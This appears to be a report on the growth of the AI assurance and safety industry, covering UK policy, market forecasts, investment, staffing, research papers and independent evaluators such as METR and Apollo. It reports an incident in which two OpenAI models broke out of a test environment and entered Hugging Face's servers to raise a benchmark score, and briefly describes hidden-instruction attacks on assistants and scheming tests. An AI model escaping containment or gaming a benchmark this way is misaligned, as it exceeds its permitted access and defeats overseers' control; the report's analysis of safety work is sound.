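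Suppose a hospital wants an independent check of software that reads X-rays. It cannot easily tell a thorough check from a superficial one, so it is tempted to choose the cheaper. Thorough testers then struggle to charge enough to cover their costs. The testers also lack information, because the software company may refuse to show them its training data to protect commercial secrets. DSIT thinks this helps explain why developers, who can see inside their own models, are the largest group of suppliers. Members of the public in its focus groups did not trust assurance that came only from a developer with profits at stake.

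The hospital also pays for a check that benefits others. If the check finds a fault and the software company corrects it, every hospital that uses the product is safer, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. This problem is probably worst for severe risks, since a test that helped to prevent a large cyberattack would protect millions of people who aren't the tester's customers.

Uncertainty about future rules gives both sides another reason to wait. The hospital does not know what evidence a regulator will want, and the tester does not know which tools to develop. In 2024 DSIT wrote that the government intended to place binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI systems, but two years later it had not done so. DSIT cites research by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, which found that more British assurance customers were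 turning to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits for guidance. Foreign laws may therefore account for some of the growth of Britain's market.

Testers, developers and customers would all benefit from common terms and standards, but they may still fail to agree on them, because a company that adopts a standard early may find that the rest of the market chooses another. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 31% named the lack of internationally standardised terminology as a barrier. Almost all respondents (98%) knew of risk assessments, but only 35% were familiar with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Of the services the survey listed, red teaming is the closest to what evaluators of frontier models sell.

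Demand may be low because some customers looked at the available tools and reasonably concluded that they were not worth the price, which would not be a market failure. DSIT found that most buyers wanted to protect their reputations, and a company can often do that with a certificate that provides little evidence that its product is safe. In that case, subsidising more of the same services would increase sales without reducing harm.

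### What the roadmap offers

The roadmap names four barriers: uncertain service quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and too little innovation. The consortium it promised started work in June 2026, led by BCS, Britain's professional body for computing. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the Chartered Quality Institute and the National Physical Laboratory among its members. The consortium will draft a code of ethics and a skills framework, and it has a year to work out what information each type of assurance service needs from its customers.

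That last task could matter most to independent testers. Some services may need only a description of how a company manages its AI, while others need the training data or the model's inner workings. The roadmap suggests technical ways to share such material safely. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tested secure computing environments in which an evaluator can examine a model without the developer handing it over. But the government plans to begin with guidelines, which a reluctant developer can ignore. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even AISI relies on developers' goodwill, and a private firm with 16 employees has less influence.

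Most of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund appears to have gone to one public body. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reported in January 2026 that the National Physical Laboratory would receive £10.5 million for a new measurement centre, which forms part of the fund. If all of that came out of the £11 million, only £500,000 would be left for other applicants. The centre will not bring assurance companies customers directly, but it could help them by providing reliable measurements, a public good that no single firm has much reason to pay for.

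These measures address some of the market failures described in Frontier better than others. Professional certification would help customers recognise competent testers, and the consortium gives the industry a place to agree on terms. Frontier also suggested incentives for companies to use assurance, but the roadmap contains no general incentive or obligation to do so, so a hospital can still wait for another to pay for the X-ray check.

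The government had reasons to be cautious about going further. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey on certifying products under an international cyber security scheme. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many companies decided against it because of the cost. A similar scheme for AI assurance could drive out the small firms that the government wants to support.

### Commercial forecasts and who makes them

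Market research companies and vendors publish far more estimates than governments do. Their figures reflect what sellers expect or hope for, but are poor evidence of actual spending.

MarketsandMarkets' *CHINA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Market* values China's AI governance market at $62.9 million in 2024 and predicts that it will grow 48% a year, to $446.7 million in 2029. The company, which sells market research, defines AI governance as the policies, processes and tools for managing risks such as bias, privacy violations and security weaknesses. The report's list of products includes data privacy tools, software for running AI models, and consulting.

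MarketsandMarkets interviews executives at vendors and customers and reads company reports and other publications. It estimates the total from the top down and from the bottom up, then compares the results with each other and with its own earlier data. This can catch arithmetic mistakes, but it cannot correct for vendors that exaggerate their prospects. The web page gives the market size as $26.32 million in one place and $62.9 million everywhere else. The leading companies it names are all Western, including IBM, Microsoft and SAP, and it does not mention Chinese suppliers such as RealAI and NetEase. An estimate based on foreign software companies could easily miss most of what Chinese customers buy.

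At the other extreme, the Chinese supplier BotSmart put the country's AI safety market at more than ¥89 billion in 2024 and ¥113 billion in 2025, and forecast ¥242 billion for 2028, in a white paper quoted by ChinaTalk. The 2024 figure is about $12 billion, which is nearly 200 times the MarketsandMarkets estimate and about 14 times that firm's figure for AI governance worldwide ($0.89 billion).

Most of this difference probably comes from how the sources define the market. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a figure for AI *anquan* could include firewalls, fraud detection and other cyber security products that use AI. MarketsandMarkets counts a much narrower set of products. BotSmart cites only "industry data" for its numbers, so readers cannot check what they include or how they were collected.

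BotSmart's growth rate is inconsistent with its market-size figures. It gives a rate of 22.3% a year, but growth from ¥89 billion to ¥242 billion in four years requires about 28%. At 22.3%, the market would reach about ¥199 billion in 2028, ¥43 billion less than the forecast. The quoted passage may have combined figures from different sources or periods.

Both companies profit from large numbers, though that does not make their figures false. MarketsandMarkets sells the full version of its forecast to vendors and investors, who have more reason to buy it if the market is growing fast. BotSmart sells compliance services, so it had no obvious reason to choose a narrow definition. Its white paper argues that rules requiring a review before launch have made AI safety spending unavoidable. Corvino, who questioned the filing vendors, doubts both the numbers and the assumption that regulation will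 keep expanding.

### Testing the ¥89 billion

One way to check BotSmart's estimate is to compare it with the upper limit of ¥480 million for help with China's 6,000 filings. BotSmart's figure for 2024 alone is 185 times that limit, or almost ¥15 million per filing.

This calculation gives an upper limit only for what companies could have spent on help with filing. It excludes the cost of content filters, security products, attacks by hired testers, monitoring after launch, and the developers' own employees who keep the blocked words and test questions up to date. These costs recur, while a company pays for help with a filing once, so the wider market could be many times larger than ¥480 million.

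If, to take an invented example, every filing represented a product with five full-time safety workers, each costing ¥400,000 a year, the annual bill would be ¥12 billion. That is 25 times the total for filing help but less than a seventh of BotSmart's figure. Reaching ¥89 billion on staff alone would take about 37 workers per filing, or more than 220,000 in all. This is hard to believe, because many filings cover simple recommendation algorithms or come from the same large company. If BotSmart's figure is accurate, it must include a lot of spending that has little to do with filing, such as general cyber security.

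The ¥480 million is about $66 million, which is close to the MarketsandMarkets estimate of $62.9 million only by coincidence. The first figure is an upper limit for one service over several years, and the second is an estimate of one year's sales of a different set of products.

### How an investor's forecast entered policy advice

The most ambitious forecast comes from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm, which predicted that the world market for "AI assurance technology" would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Sales would have to more than double every year for seven years.

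*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) used this forecast to argue for British government support. The forecast covers five kinds of technology: methods for aligning AI with its developers' goals, security for AI systems and their infrastructure, auditing tools, risk management tools, and ways of identifying AI-generated content and AI agents. Some of these products did not yet exist. If Britain won 8.5% of the market, the same as its share of world cyber security sales in 2022, its companies would earn almost $24 billion (£18 billion) a year by 2030. The paper recommended that the government spend £10 million on early-stage grants and £50 million on prizes and similar rewards.

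The case for grants does not depend entirely on the £18 billion forecast, because public support can make sense when private investors will not pay for useful research. But the forecast makes the potential return look very large. The £18 billion is for 2030 and is nearly three times Frontier's trend projection for 2035, although one figure measures revenue and the other gross value added (GVA).

DSIT also linked to the website that carries Juniper's report when it wrote that the global assurance market would become a multi-billion-dollar industry. In January 2026, Karner and colleagues repeated the $276 billion forecast as the result of "modelling", citing *Assuring growth* without mentioning Juniper. Every version comes from one investor, but a reader who saw the number in all three places might think the sources confirmed it independently.

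Juniper's starting figure for 2023 is also hard to reconcile with the British study. Frontier's £1.01 billion was worth about $1.3 billion, which is roughly four-fifths of Juniper's figure for the whole world and more than MarketsandMarkets' world figure for 2024. Britain's share looks this large only because Frontier counted more kinds of work, including work that developers do on their own products.

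The table sorts the estimates by what they count. None separates out work on severe risks from frontier AI, so none measures the AI safety industry in its narrow sense.

| What the estimate counts | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UK firms that do nothing but protect AI systems from attack | DSIT, 2025 | 14 firms |
| All UK firms that protect AI systems from attack | DSIT, 2025 | 66 firms |
| UK firms that specialise in AI assurance | DSIT, 2024 | 84 firms, £0.36 billion GVA |
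| All UK firms that supply AI assurance | DSIT, 2024 | 524 firms, £1.01 billion GVA |
| UK firms that supply data assurance, with or without AI | UK government | 890 firms, 30,000 staff |
| Help with Chinese filings, all years to March 2026 | Calculated from ChinaTalk | About ¥480 million ($66 million) at the highest quoted price |
| AI governance products in China, 2024 | MarketsandMarkets | $62.9 million |
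| AI governance products worldwide, 2024 | MarketsandMarkets | $0.89 billion |
| AI safety in China, without a stated definition, 2024 | BotSmart, quoted by ChinaTalk | More than ¥89 billion ($12 billion) |
| AI assurance technology worldwide, 2023 | Juniper Ventures, quoted by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways | $1.6 billion |
| AI assurance technology worldwide, including products not yet invented, 2030 | Juniper Ventures, quoted by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways | $276 billion (forecast) |

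## Investment, staff and research papers since 2022

Investment, staff numbers and published research have all risen steeply since 2022. They are better evidence of growth than market forecasts because they measure what has already happened. If policy drove the increase, growth should have sped up after governments acted in late 2023 and slowed, at least in the United States, after Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025.

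### Money for start-ups

AI security start-ups raised $122.2 million in 2022 and about $130.7 million in the first three quarters of 2023, according to figures from the investment tracker PitchBook in Axios' *Inside the startup market trying to capitalize on AI security*. At that pace, the 2023 total would have been 43% higher than the 2022 total. HiddenLayer, which guards AI models against tampering, raised $50 million in a single round in 2023, equal to 38% of the nine-month total.

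Later figures use different definitions. The closest match is New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026), which covers companies whose core activity is reducing harm from AI systems. It found that they raised $369 million in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. New Market Pitch sells reports on this market, so it benefits from showing rapid growth, but the nine rounds it names for 2026 add up to its total.

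Two of those nine rounds, for LMArena and Goodfire, raised $150 million each. LMArena ranks AI models by users' votes, which helps customers find a capable model at least as much as a safe one. Goodfire works on interpretability and has a stronger claim to be a safety company. The other seven companies raised $139 million between them, compared with $96 million for four companies in the same months of 2025.

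Part of the rise reflects a good period for raising money. *Cybersecurity Almanac* (McAlpine, Yegikyan and Pollock, 2026) reports that financing for all cyber security companies rose by 52% in 2025, to $20.7 billion. New Market Pitch's total for AI safety rose by 70% that year, somewhat faster than the wider industry's.

Totals reported for AI security are much larger. Software Strategies Blog's *AI Security market 2025 funding data, top startups, and the ServiceNow factor* used data from Crunchbase, another investment database, and counted $8.5 billion in funding for 175 start-ups in 2024 and 2025. Only 13 of these, with $414 million in total, concentrate on securing AI systems. The others include network security firms and companies that use AI to detect ordinary cyberattacks. Even the 13 include a company that trains employees to recognise attacks made with AI.

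The most recent broad figure has the same problem. Momentum Cyber, an investment bank that advises on such deals, reports in its *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026) that AI security companies received about $3 billion in the first half of 2026, or 40% of the $7.5 billion invested in cyber security. At least $565 million of the $3 billion went to Tenex, Armadin and Kai, which use AI to defend against attackers. Bloomberg Government's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026) also describes Tenex as part of a boom in companies that use AI against cyberattacks. Comparing the $3 billion with PitchBook's $122.2 million for 2022 would suggest 25-fold growth, but much of that is due to the change of definition.

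Including Safe Superintelligence would distort the total even more. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence, which it calls its only product. It has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, according to Economist figures cited in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). If that were added to New Market Pitch's total of $1.43 billion for January 2024 to May 2026, the company would account for 85% of investment in AI safety.

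| What the total covers | Source | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| 13 start-ups that secure AI systems, 2024–25 | Software Strategies Blog | $414 million |
| Companies that do only AI safety, 2024–25 | New Market Pitch | $995 million |
| All "AI security" start-ups, 2024–25 | Software Strategies Blog | $8.5 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence, since June 2024 | Singh | $8 billion |

Investment in Safe Superintelligence should be excluded from the count for the same reason as investment in OpenAI. The company's researchers may do a lot of safety work, but investors are paying for a more capable model, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $8 billion goes to making it safe.

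Counting deals instead of dollars reduces the effect of giant rounds. DataTribe, which invests in young cyber security companies, classified American seed deals, usually a start-up's first substantial investment. AI security made up close to a quarter of cyber security seed deals in the second quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026), and more than a third in the third quarter, according to its *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). The total number of cyber security seed deals fell in both quarters, so the share rose partly because other kinds of company raised money less often.

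### Purchases by large security firms

Established security companies have bought many of the start-ups in PitchBook's early figures. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases within 18 months.

| Buyer | Start-up | Price | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | A new product line for protecting AI |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Tests of AI models |
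| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Controls on how a company uses AI |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Guardrails for language models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detection of attacks on AI |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Monitoring of employees' use of AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Defences for models in use |
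| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Checks for weaknesses in customers' AI |

The prices, several of which are estimates, add up to roughly $2.6 billion. Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, thinks the purchasers wanted skilled staff and a quick route to market, and feared being the only large security company with nothing to offer on AI. It does not mention safety rules as a motive, but it does include government policy among the sellers' reasons, because small companies struggle to meet each country's demands for local control of technology. Protectionist rules may therefore have reduced the number of independent firms.

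Early investors did well. Lakera had raised $30 million by July 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and Check Point later bought the company for about ten times that. Such returns attract more investors whether or not a government encourages them.

Acquisitions of AI security companies are becoming more frequent. Momentum Cyber counted 10 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. In July 2026 the data security company Cyera announced a deal to buy Oasis Security, which works on the security of AI agents, at a $1 billion valuation.

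Adding these acquisition prices to the venture funding would overstate investment in new safety work, because the money goes to a start-up's shareholders. Acquisitions also make later growth harder to track. Once F5 owns CalypsoAI, spending on CalypsoAI's products comes out of F5's general budget, and no investment database records it.

### Counting the people

Stephen McAleese estimated that the AI safety field had about 400 full-time equivalent staff in 2022 and 1,100 by September 2025. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, and staff in policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500.

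McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and summarises the results. He then looked at each organisation's website, its employees' LinkedIn profiles and its published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of FTEs. For the large laboratories he relied on research agendas and papers, and tried to count only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. He estimated 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Some readers thought these figures were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40.

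The method misses people who work on safety outside organisations known for it, including many university researchers, and it includes few Chinese groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California said it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. Smaller errors inflated the count. The first version listed Apart Research twice and credited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge with 25 FTEs, although a staff member there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

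Some companies that are large in the investment figures are small in the staff figures or missing from them. Lakera, which Check Point bought for about $300 million, counts as three FTEs in McAleese's list, presumably because most of its employees build and sell products. Safe Superintelligence is not in the list.

Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years implies an annual rate of

(1,100 ÷ 400)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 40%

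Yet the curve that McAleese fitted to his revised data shows technical staff growing by only 21% a year, and he estimates growth in the non-technical field at about 30%. These rates are lower partly because they cover the whole period since 2010, including a slow first decade. Comparing his two counts also overstates growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the first count.

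He also changed how he estimated staff in past years. In the first model, each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. In the second, each has its current number of staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010 as well as in 2025. This makes the estimates for the early years too high and the growth rate too low.

By this second method, the organisations in the 2025 list that existed in 2022 have about 400 technical FTEs, a third more than McAleese's original estimate for 2022. If the true 2022 figure is between 300 and 400, technical staff grew by between 50% and 100% over the three years. The current total may also be too low. One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising the figures for past years, and inferred that the field in 2025 could be 50–100% larger than he estimated. McAleese replied that the change of model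 explained part of the pattern.

The list shows one direct effect of policy, the jobs governments created in new public bodies. It gives Britain's AI Security Institute 75 FTEs, the EU's AI Office 50, the American testing centre 10 and China's CnAISDA 10. None of these bodies existed in 2022, so together they account for 145 of the 700 extra FTEs, or about a fifth. Private employers would probably not have created the same jobs. The figure for CnAISDA is doubtful, since it had no dedicated staff in 2025, but the British figure may be too low, because the institute says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff.

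The expansion of AI itself is an obvious candidate to explain the rest of the increase. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. OpenAI is an extreme case, but with the largest AI companies growing so quickly, special favour from governments is not obviously the reason the AI safety field almost tripled.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

The best data series for dating the industry's growth covers research papers. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

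The number of AI safety papers at the conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. The conferences also grew enormously, so a better guide than the number is the share of papers, which rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

Using the same classifier and instructions for every year prevents the common error of widening the definition of safety as the field grows. This method cannot correct for changes in how researchers describe their work, because the model was given only titles and abstracts. For example, a researcher studying why image classifiers fail might have called the work robustness in 2019 and safety in 2025.

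The compilers refined the instructions several times and published the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can look for mistakes. They acknowledge that the line between safety and neighbouring subjects is fuzzy. They also warn that a paper can count as safety but have little to do with severe risks, and that language models judge this relevance poorly. They estimate an error rate only for authors' links to safety organisations, and think they missed about 10% of these.

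Most of the papers are on subjects that were already part of machine learning. Interpretability accounts for 657, and methods of training models to behave as intended account for 457. Only 55 are about tests for dangerous capabilities, and three are about biological risks, a priority for the British and American institutes. If governments had steered academic research, there might be more papers on those subjects. But research on biological weapons is sensitive, and much of it appears in technical reports or stays private, so the low counts are only weak evidence that governments had little influence.

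Philanthropic funding does not explain most of the growth either. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is credited in 120 of the papers, and the next most credited philanthropic funder in 10. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder that the compilers tracked. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers they could check had such a link. Most of the new authors therefore come from outside the specialist field. They may still depend on public research grants, which the comparison of philanthropic funders does not cover.

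The conference data do not count Chinese authors separately. Concordia AI's count of Chinese frontier safety papers, which uses a different definition, also rose, by more than half between June 2025 and April 2026. China's filing rules do not require frontier safety research.

### How the dates line up

The investment figures in the table below come from PitchBook for 2022 and 2023 and from New Market Pitch for later years, so part of the jump in 2024 is due to the change of source.

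| Year | Investment in start-ups | Staff (FTEs) | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $122 million | 400 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | $131 million (to September) | – | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | $369 million | – | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | $626 million | 1,100 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | $439 million (to May) | – | 999 (two conferences) | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers more than tripled in 2024, the year after the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 fits the timing better than either policy event. Researchers submit papers months before a conference and begin the work earlier still, so many of the papers accepted in 2024 must have been under way before the summit and the order. ChatGPT's release gave academics a new kind of system to study and about a year to do the research.

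Investment also began to rise too early for the main policies to have caused it. PitchBook's figures for 2023 end in September, before the summit and the order and only weeks after China's filing rules took effect. Axios noted at the time that governments were already discussing regulation, so some investors may have been expecting new rules.

### Chatbots, data leaks and incidents

Lakera's history shows how customers could create this market without government help. The company began in 2021 by protecting software for biometrics and medical imaging. Its chief executive, David Haber, told Axios that it switched to securing AI models at the end of 2022 because customers asked it to. The switch came more than seven months before the first of the policies discussed here took effect.

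McAlpine and his colleagues at Momentum Cyber also trace the boom to ChatGPT. They mention the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk management framework, but as rules that the new companies help customers follow. Zabelin (2025), writing for PitchBook in *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment*, also treats policy as secondary, saying that regulation and public spending are reinforcing demand from companies. His analysis covers companies that use AI for cyber security, so it applies only indirectly to those that make AI safe.

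Customers' greatest fear seems to be losing control of their data. An employee who pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot may send it to another company's servers, and an attacker can hide instructions in a document that make an AI assistant reveal private files. Dropbox and the bank Citi use Lakera's software, which is meant to block such attacks. Fortune (2025) names WitnessAI, Zenity and two other start-ups that monitor the AI tools employees use, including ones their employer has not approved. These risks give companies a reason to buy such products even where no law mentions AI.

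Policy plays some part in this motive. A data leak costs more where privacy law imposes fines, though that law is older than the policies on AI safety. Governments are also customers. In 2023 CalypsoAI, which stops sensitive data from reaching outside models, sold mostly to the US government, including the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. The agencies were buying protection for themselves, but their contracts supported the start-up as a grant would have.

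Incidents are a more recent influence on investment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better benchmark score. AI security's share of seed deals rose that quarter, and most of the companies in the category were working on ways to secure agents. The incident cannot have started this trend, because all but one of the companies in the category were already doing such work in the previous quarter. Investors had already noticed that businesses were giving agents access to their systems, though the incident may have strengthened their conviction.

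Ralston, who founded the Safe AI Fund to invest in safety start-ups, writes in *How profits can drive AI safety* that people who back these companies are "chasing returns". He argues that neither regulation nor philanthropy will be enough to make safety work widespread. He concedes that markets are unlikely to deal with some of the gravest dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control, and that these need public money. If he is right, private demand could keep the broad industry growing but do much less for the narrow one.

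### Growth after the American reversal

Investment did not fall after the US government changed its policy in 2025. According to New Market Pitch, North American companies received about $262 million in 2024 and $551 million in 2025, and 97% of all investment in the first five months of 2026.

Europe, which had just passed the most extensive AI law in the world, attracted far less investment. Its AI safety companies raised about $56 million in 2025 and $3.2 million in the first five months of 2026. The comparison is partly unfair to Europe, because American start-ups have always found it easier to raise money and can sell compliance software to European customers. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that strict rules persuade investors to back safety companies in the places that adopt them.

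The number of safety papers doubled in 2025, and their share rose again in 2026. Some of this growth came from earlier decisions, because a doctoral student who chose a safety topic in 2023 would still be publishing on it two years later. McAleese's count ends eight months after the repeal, which is too early to show whether American organisations later cut staff.

Continued growth therefore implies that the industry did not need the White House's approval to expand. It does not show that the industry could manage without any government support, because Washington only partly reversed its policies, and American states, Britain and the EU continued with their own. Companies that sold in several countries still had encouragement from other governments.

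### What the timing cannot prove

ChatGPT alarmed governments and their voters and also created customers for safety products, so policy and the industry would have grown together even if neither had affected the other. This is the main reason that their similar timing is poor evidence that policy made the industry grow.

Growth that came before a law may still be partly due to it, because investors try to anticipate policy. DNV, a certification firm, has committed $2.5 million to the second fund of Juniper Ventures, the investor behind the $276 billion forecast. A fund like this buys shares in very young companies and waits years to sell them, so its managers have to guess what rules will apply by then.

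The figures also don't show how large the industry would have been without government action. If Trump had not repealed Biden's order, investment might still have grown by 70% in 2025, or it might have grown by 100%.

How people came to buy a service or take a job is better evidence of policy's effect than dates are. This evidence shows that policy created the market for Chinese filing documents and the jobs at state institutes. It suggests that venture funding and academic papers grew mainly because AI spread, and that policy added an amount nobody has measured.

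Illinois's audit requirement may eventually allow a better test. If the developers it covers start spending much more on outside auditors in 2028 while similar companies just below the revenue threshold do not, the law will be the most likely reason. There will be few companies on either side of the threshold, so even this comparison will leave some doubt.

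## Independent evaluators and the donors who pay for them

Illinois's audit law and the September accord both depend on qualified outsiders, who are scarce. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies. He told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI systems. Fewer still test frontier models for severe risks, and most of those are non-profits.

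### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022 inside another non-profit, and it became a separate charity at the end of 2023. Its 2024 tax return, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists revenue of $13.6 million, almost all from contributions, and expenses of $8.2 million. It lists no income from selling services, which fits METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies.

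The donors METR names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Geoff Ralston of the Safe AI Fund. Britain's AISI has also given money, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office on loss of control.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, had revenue of $6.9 million in 2024 and spent $1.7 million, according to the charity database Siviq. Both charities took in over $5 million more than they spent that year. New charities often receive several years of funding at once, so the surpluses don't prove that either had plenty of money.

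The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. It develops and tests methods for auditing frontier developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

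Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for scheming (a model secretly pursuing goals of its own), began as a project sponsored by a charity. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) says it had told foundations since 2023 that this might happen. It can now take investment and sell products, and its monitoring team is hiring people to build them. But a company doesn't have to publish its tax return as a charity does, so the public will probably learn less about who pays Apollo. Apollo lists Daniel Kokotajlo as a member of its board. He wants the law to require outside evaluations, which would probably bring Apollo customers.

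Vals AI is an ordinary start-up that measures how well models do tasks in particular industries. A law firm could use its results to choose a capable model, so much of its work counts as AI safety only under a broad definition, if at all.

### The money that arrived in 2026

In late 2025 METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). On 14 August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million in the previous six months. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares this with the $13.6 million of contributions in 2024, about a fifth as much, but the figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. If they spread the $71 million over three years, METR would receive about $24 million a year, still nearly three times what it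 spent in 2024.

Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. That money came from investors who expect a return, so it isn't comparable with METR's donations or either organisation's income.

Both announcements came before the September accord, so the accord cannot explain them. Most of METR's six months had also passed before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Donors were probably reacting to the rapid improvement of AI agents, though some may have expected laws like the one Illinois passed in July.

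Money has not ended the staff shortage. Barnes told Business Insider that METR's problem was talent, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR then had around 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, roughly twice what its best-paid employees earned in 2024. It has since hired from leading doctoral programmes, but in October it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. When evaluators and developers compete for the same few people, some of each new donation goes on higher pay rather than more testing.

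### From access agreement to published report

Before a pre-release evaluation starts, the developer and the evaluator sign a contract that sets out what to test, when, and what the evaluator must keep secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename.

The developer then gives access, usually by letting the evaluator send questions to the model over the internet. The evaluator may get several versions, including one without the usual safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied early versions as well as the candidates for release. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods.

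After the tests, the developer reviews the findings. Under the OpenAI terms set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), work done before release is confidential, and evaluators need the company's approval to publish it. Once the model is out, they may publish without approval only on tests they ran independently on the public version. OpenAI can therefore hold back a warning during the weeks when it would be most useful. Results usually appear in the developer's system card, a report issued with the model, and some evaluators also publish their own full reports.

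A developer can limit the work at each stage.

| What the developer controls | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI's agreement with METR on the Hugging Face investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training |
| Time | OpenAI gave SecureBio four working days with Astra |
| Version tested | AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 |
| Amount of testing | Evaluators often share one connection with a cap on its use |
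| Publication | Google received a confidential report on its Gemini model, and no safety score became public |

Even a well-funded state institute can run into these limits, as the GPT-5.5 case described in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) shows.

The Gemini case comes from an AVERI pilot that solved a different problem, how to keep test questions secret from the developer. An evaluator who sends questions to a company's servers reveals them, and the company could then train its next model to pass. The company could instead hand over the model itself, but developers almost never do. AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents neither side can read. Both approved the code in advance. Google then loaded an encrypted copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AVERI loaded its encrypted questions, and only AVERI could decrypt the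 answers.

The seal was imperfect because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services verified the enclave. The pilot also used a model small enough to run on a single chip. The technical report on the pilot puts the computing overhead below 5% and says the main expense was legal agreements and code review. Those costs should fall as the two sides reuse contracts, so the method could become practical for larger models, though it doesn't give evaluators any right to publish.

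METR's access has improved since its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did not consider those tests audits, because it had neither enough access nor any right to tell outsiders what it found. For its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). A smaller or less well-known evaluator might not get the same terms.

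Developers do have reasons to be careful. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it is an attractive target because it holds secrets from four rival companies.

### What evaluators complain about

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers say they now get days with a new model, down from weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. AEF-1, a standard that METR's staff helped to write, recommends at least 20 working days. This does not settle how long is enough, because the standard represents what evaluators think they need rather than terms that developers have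 accepted.

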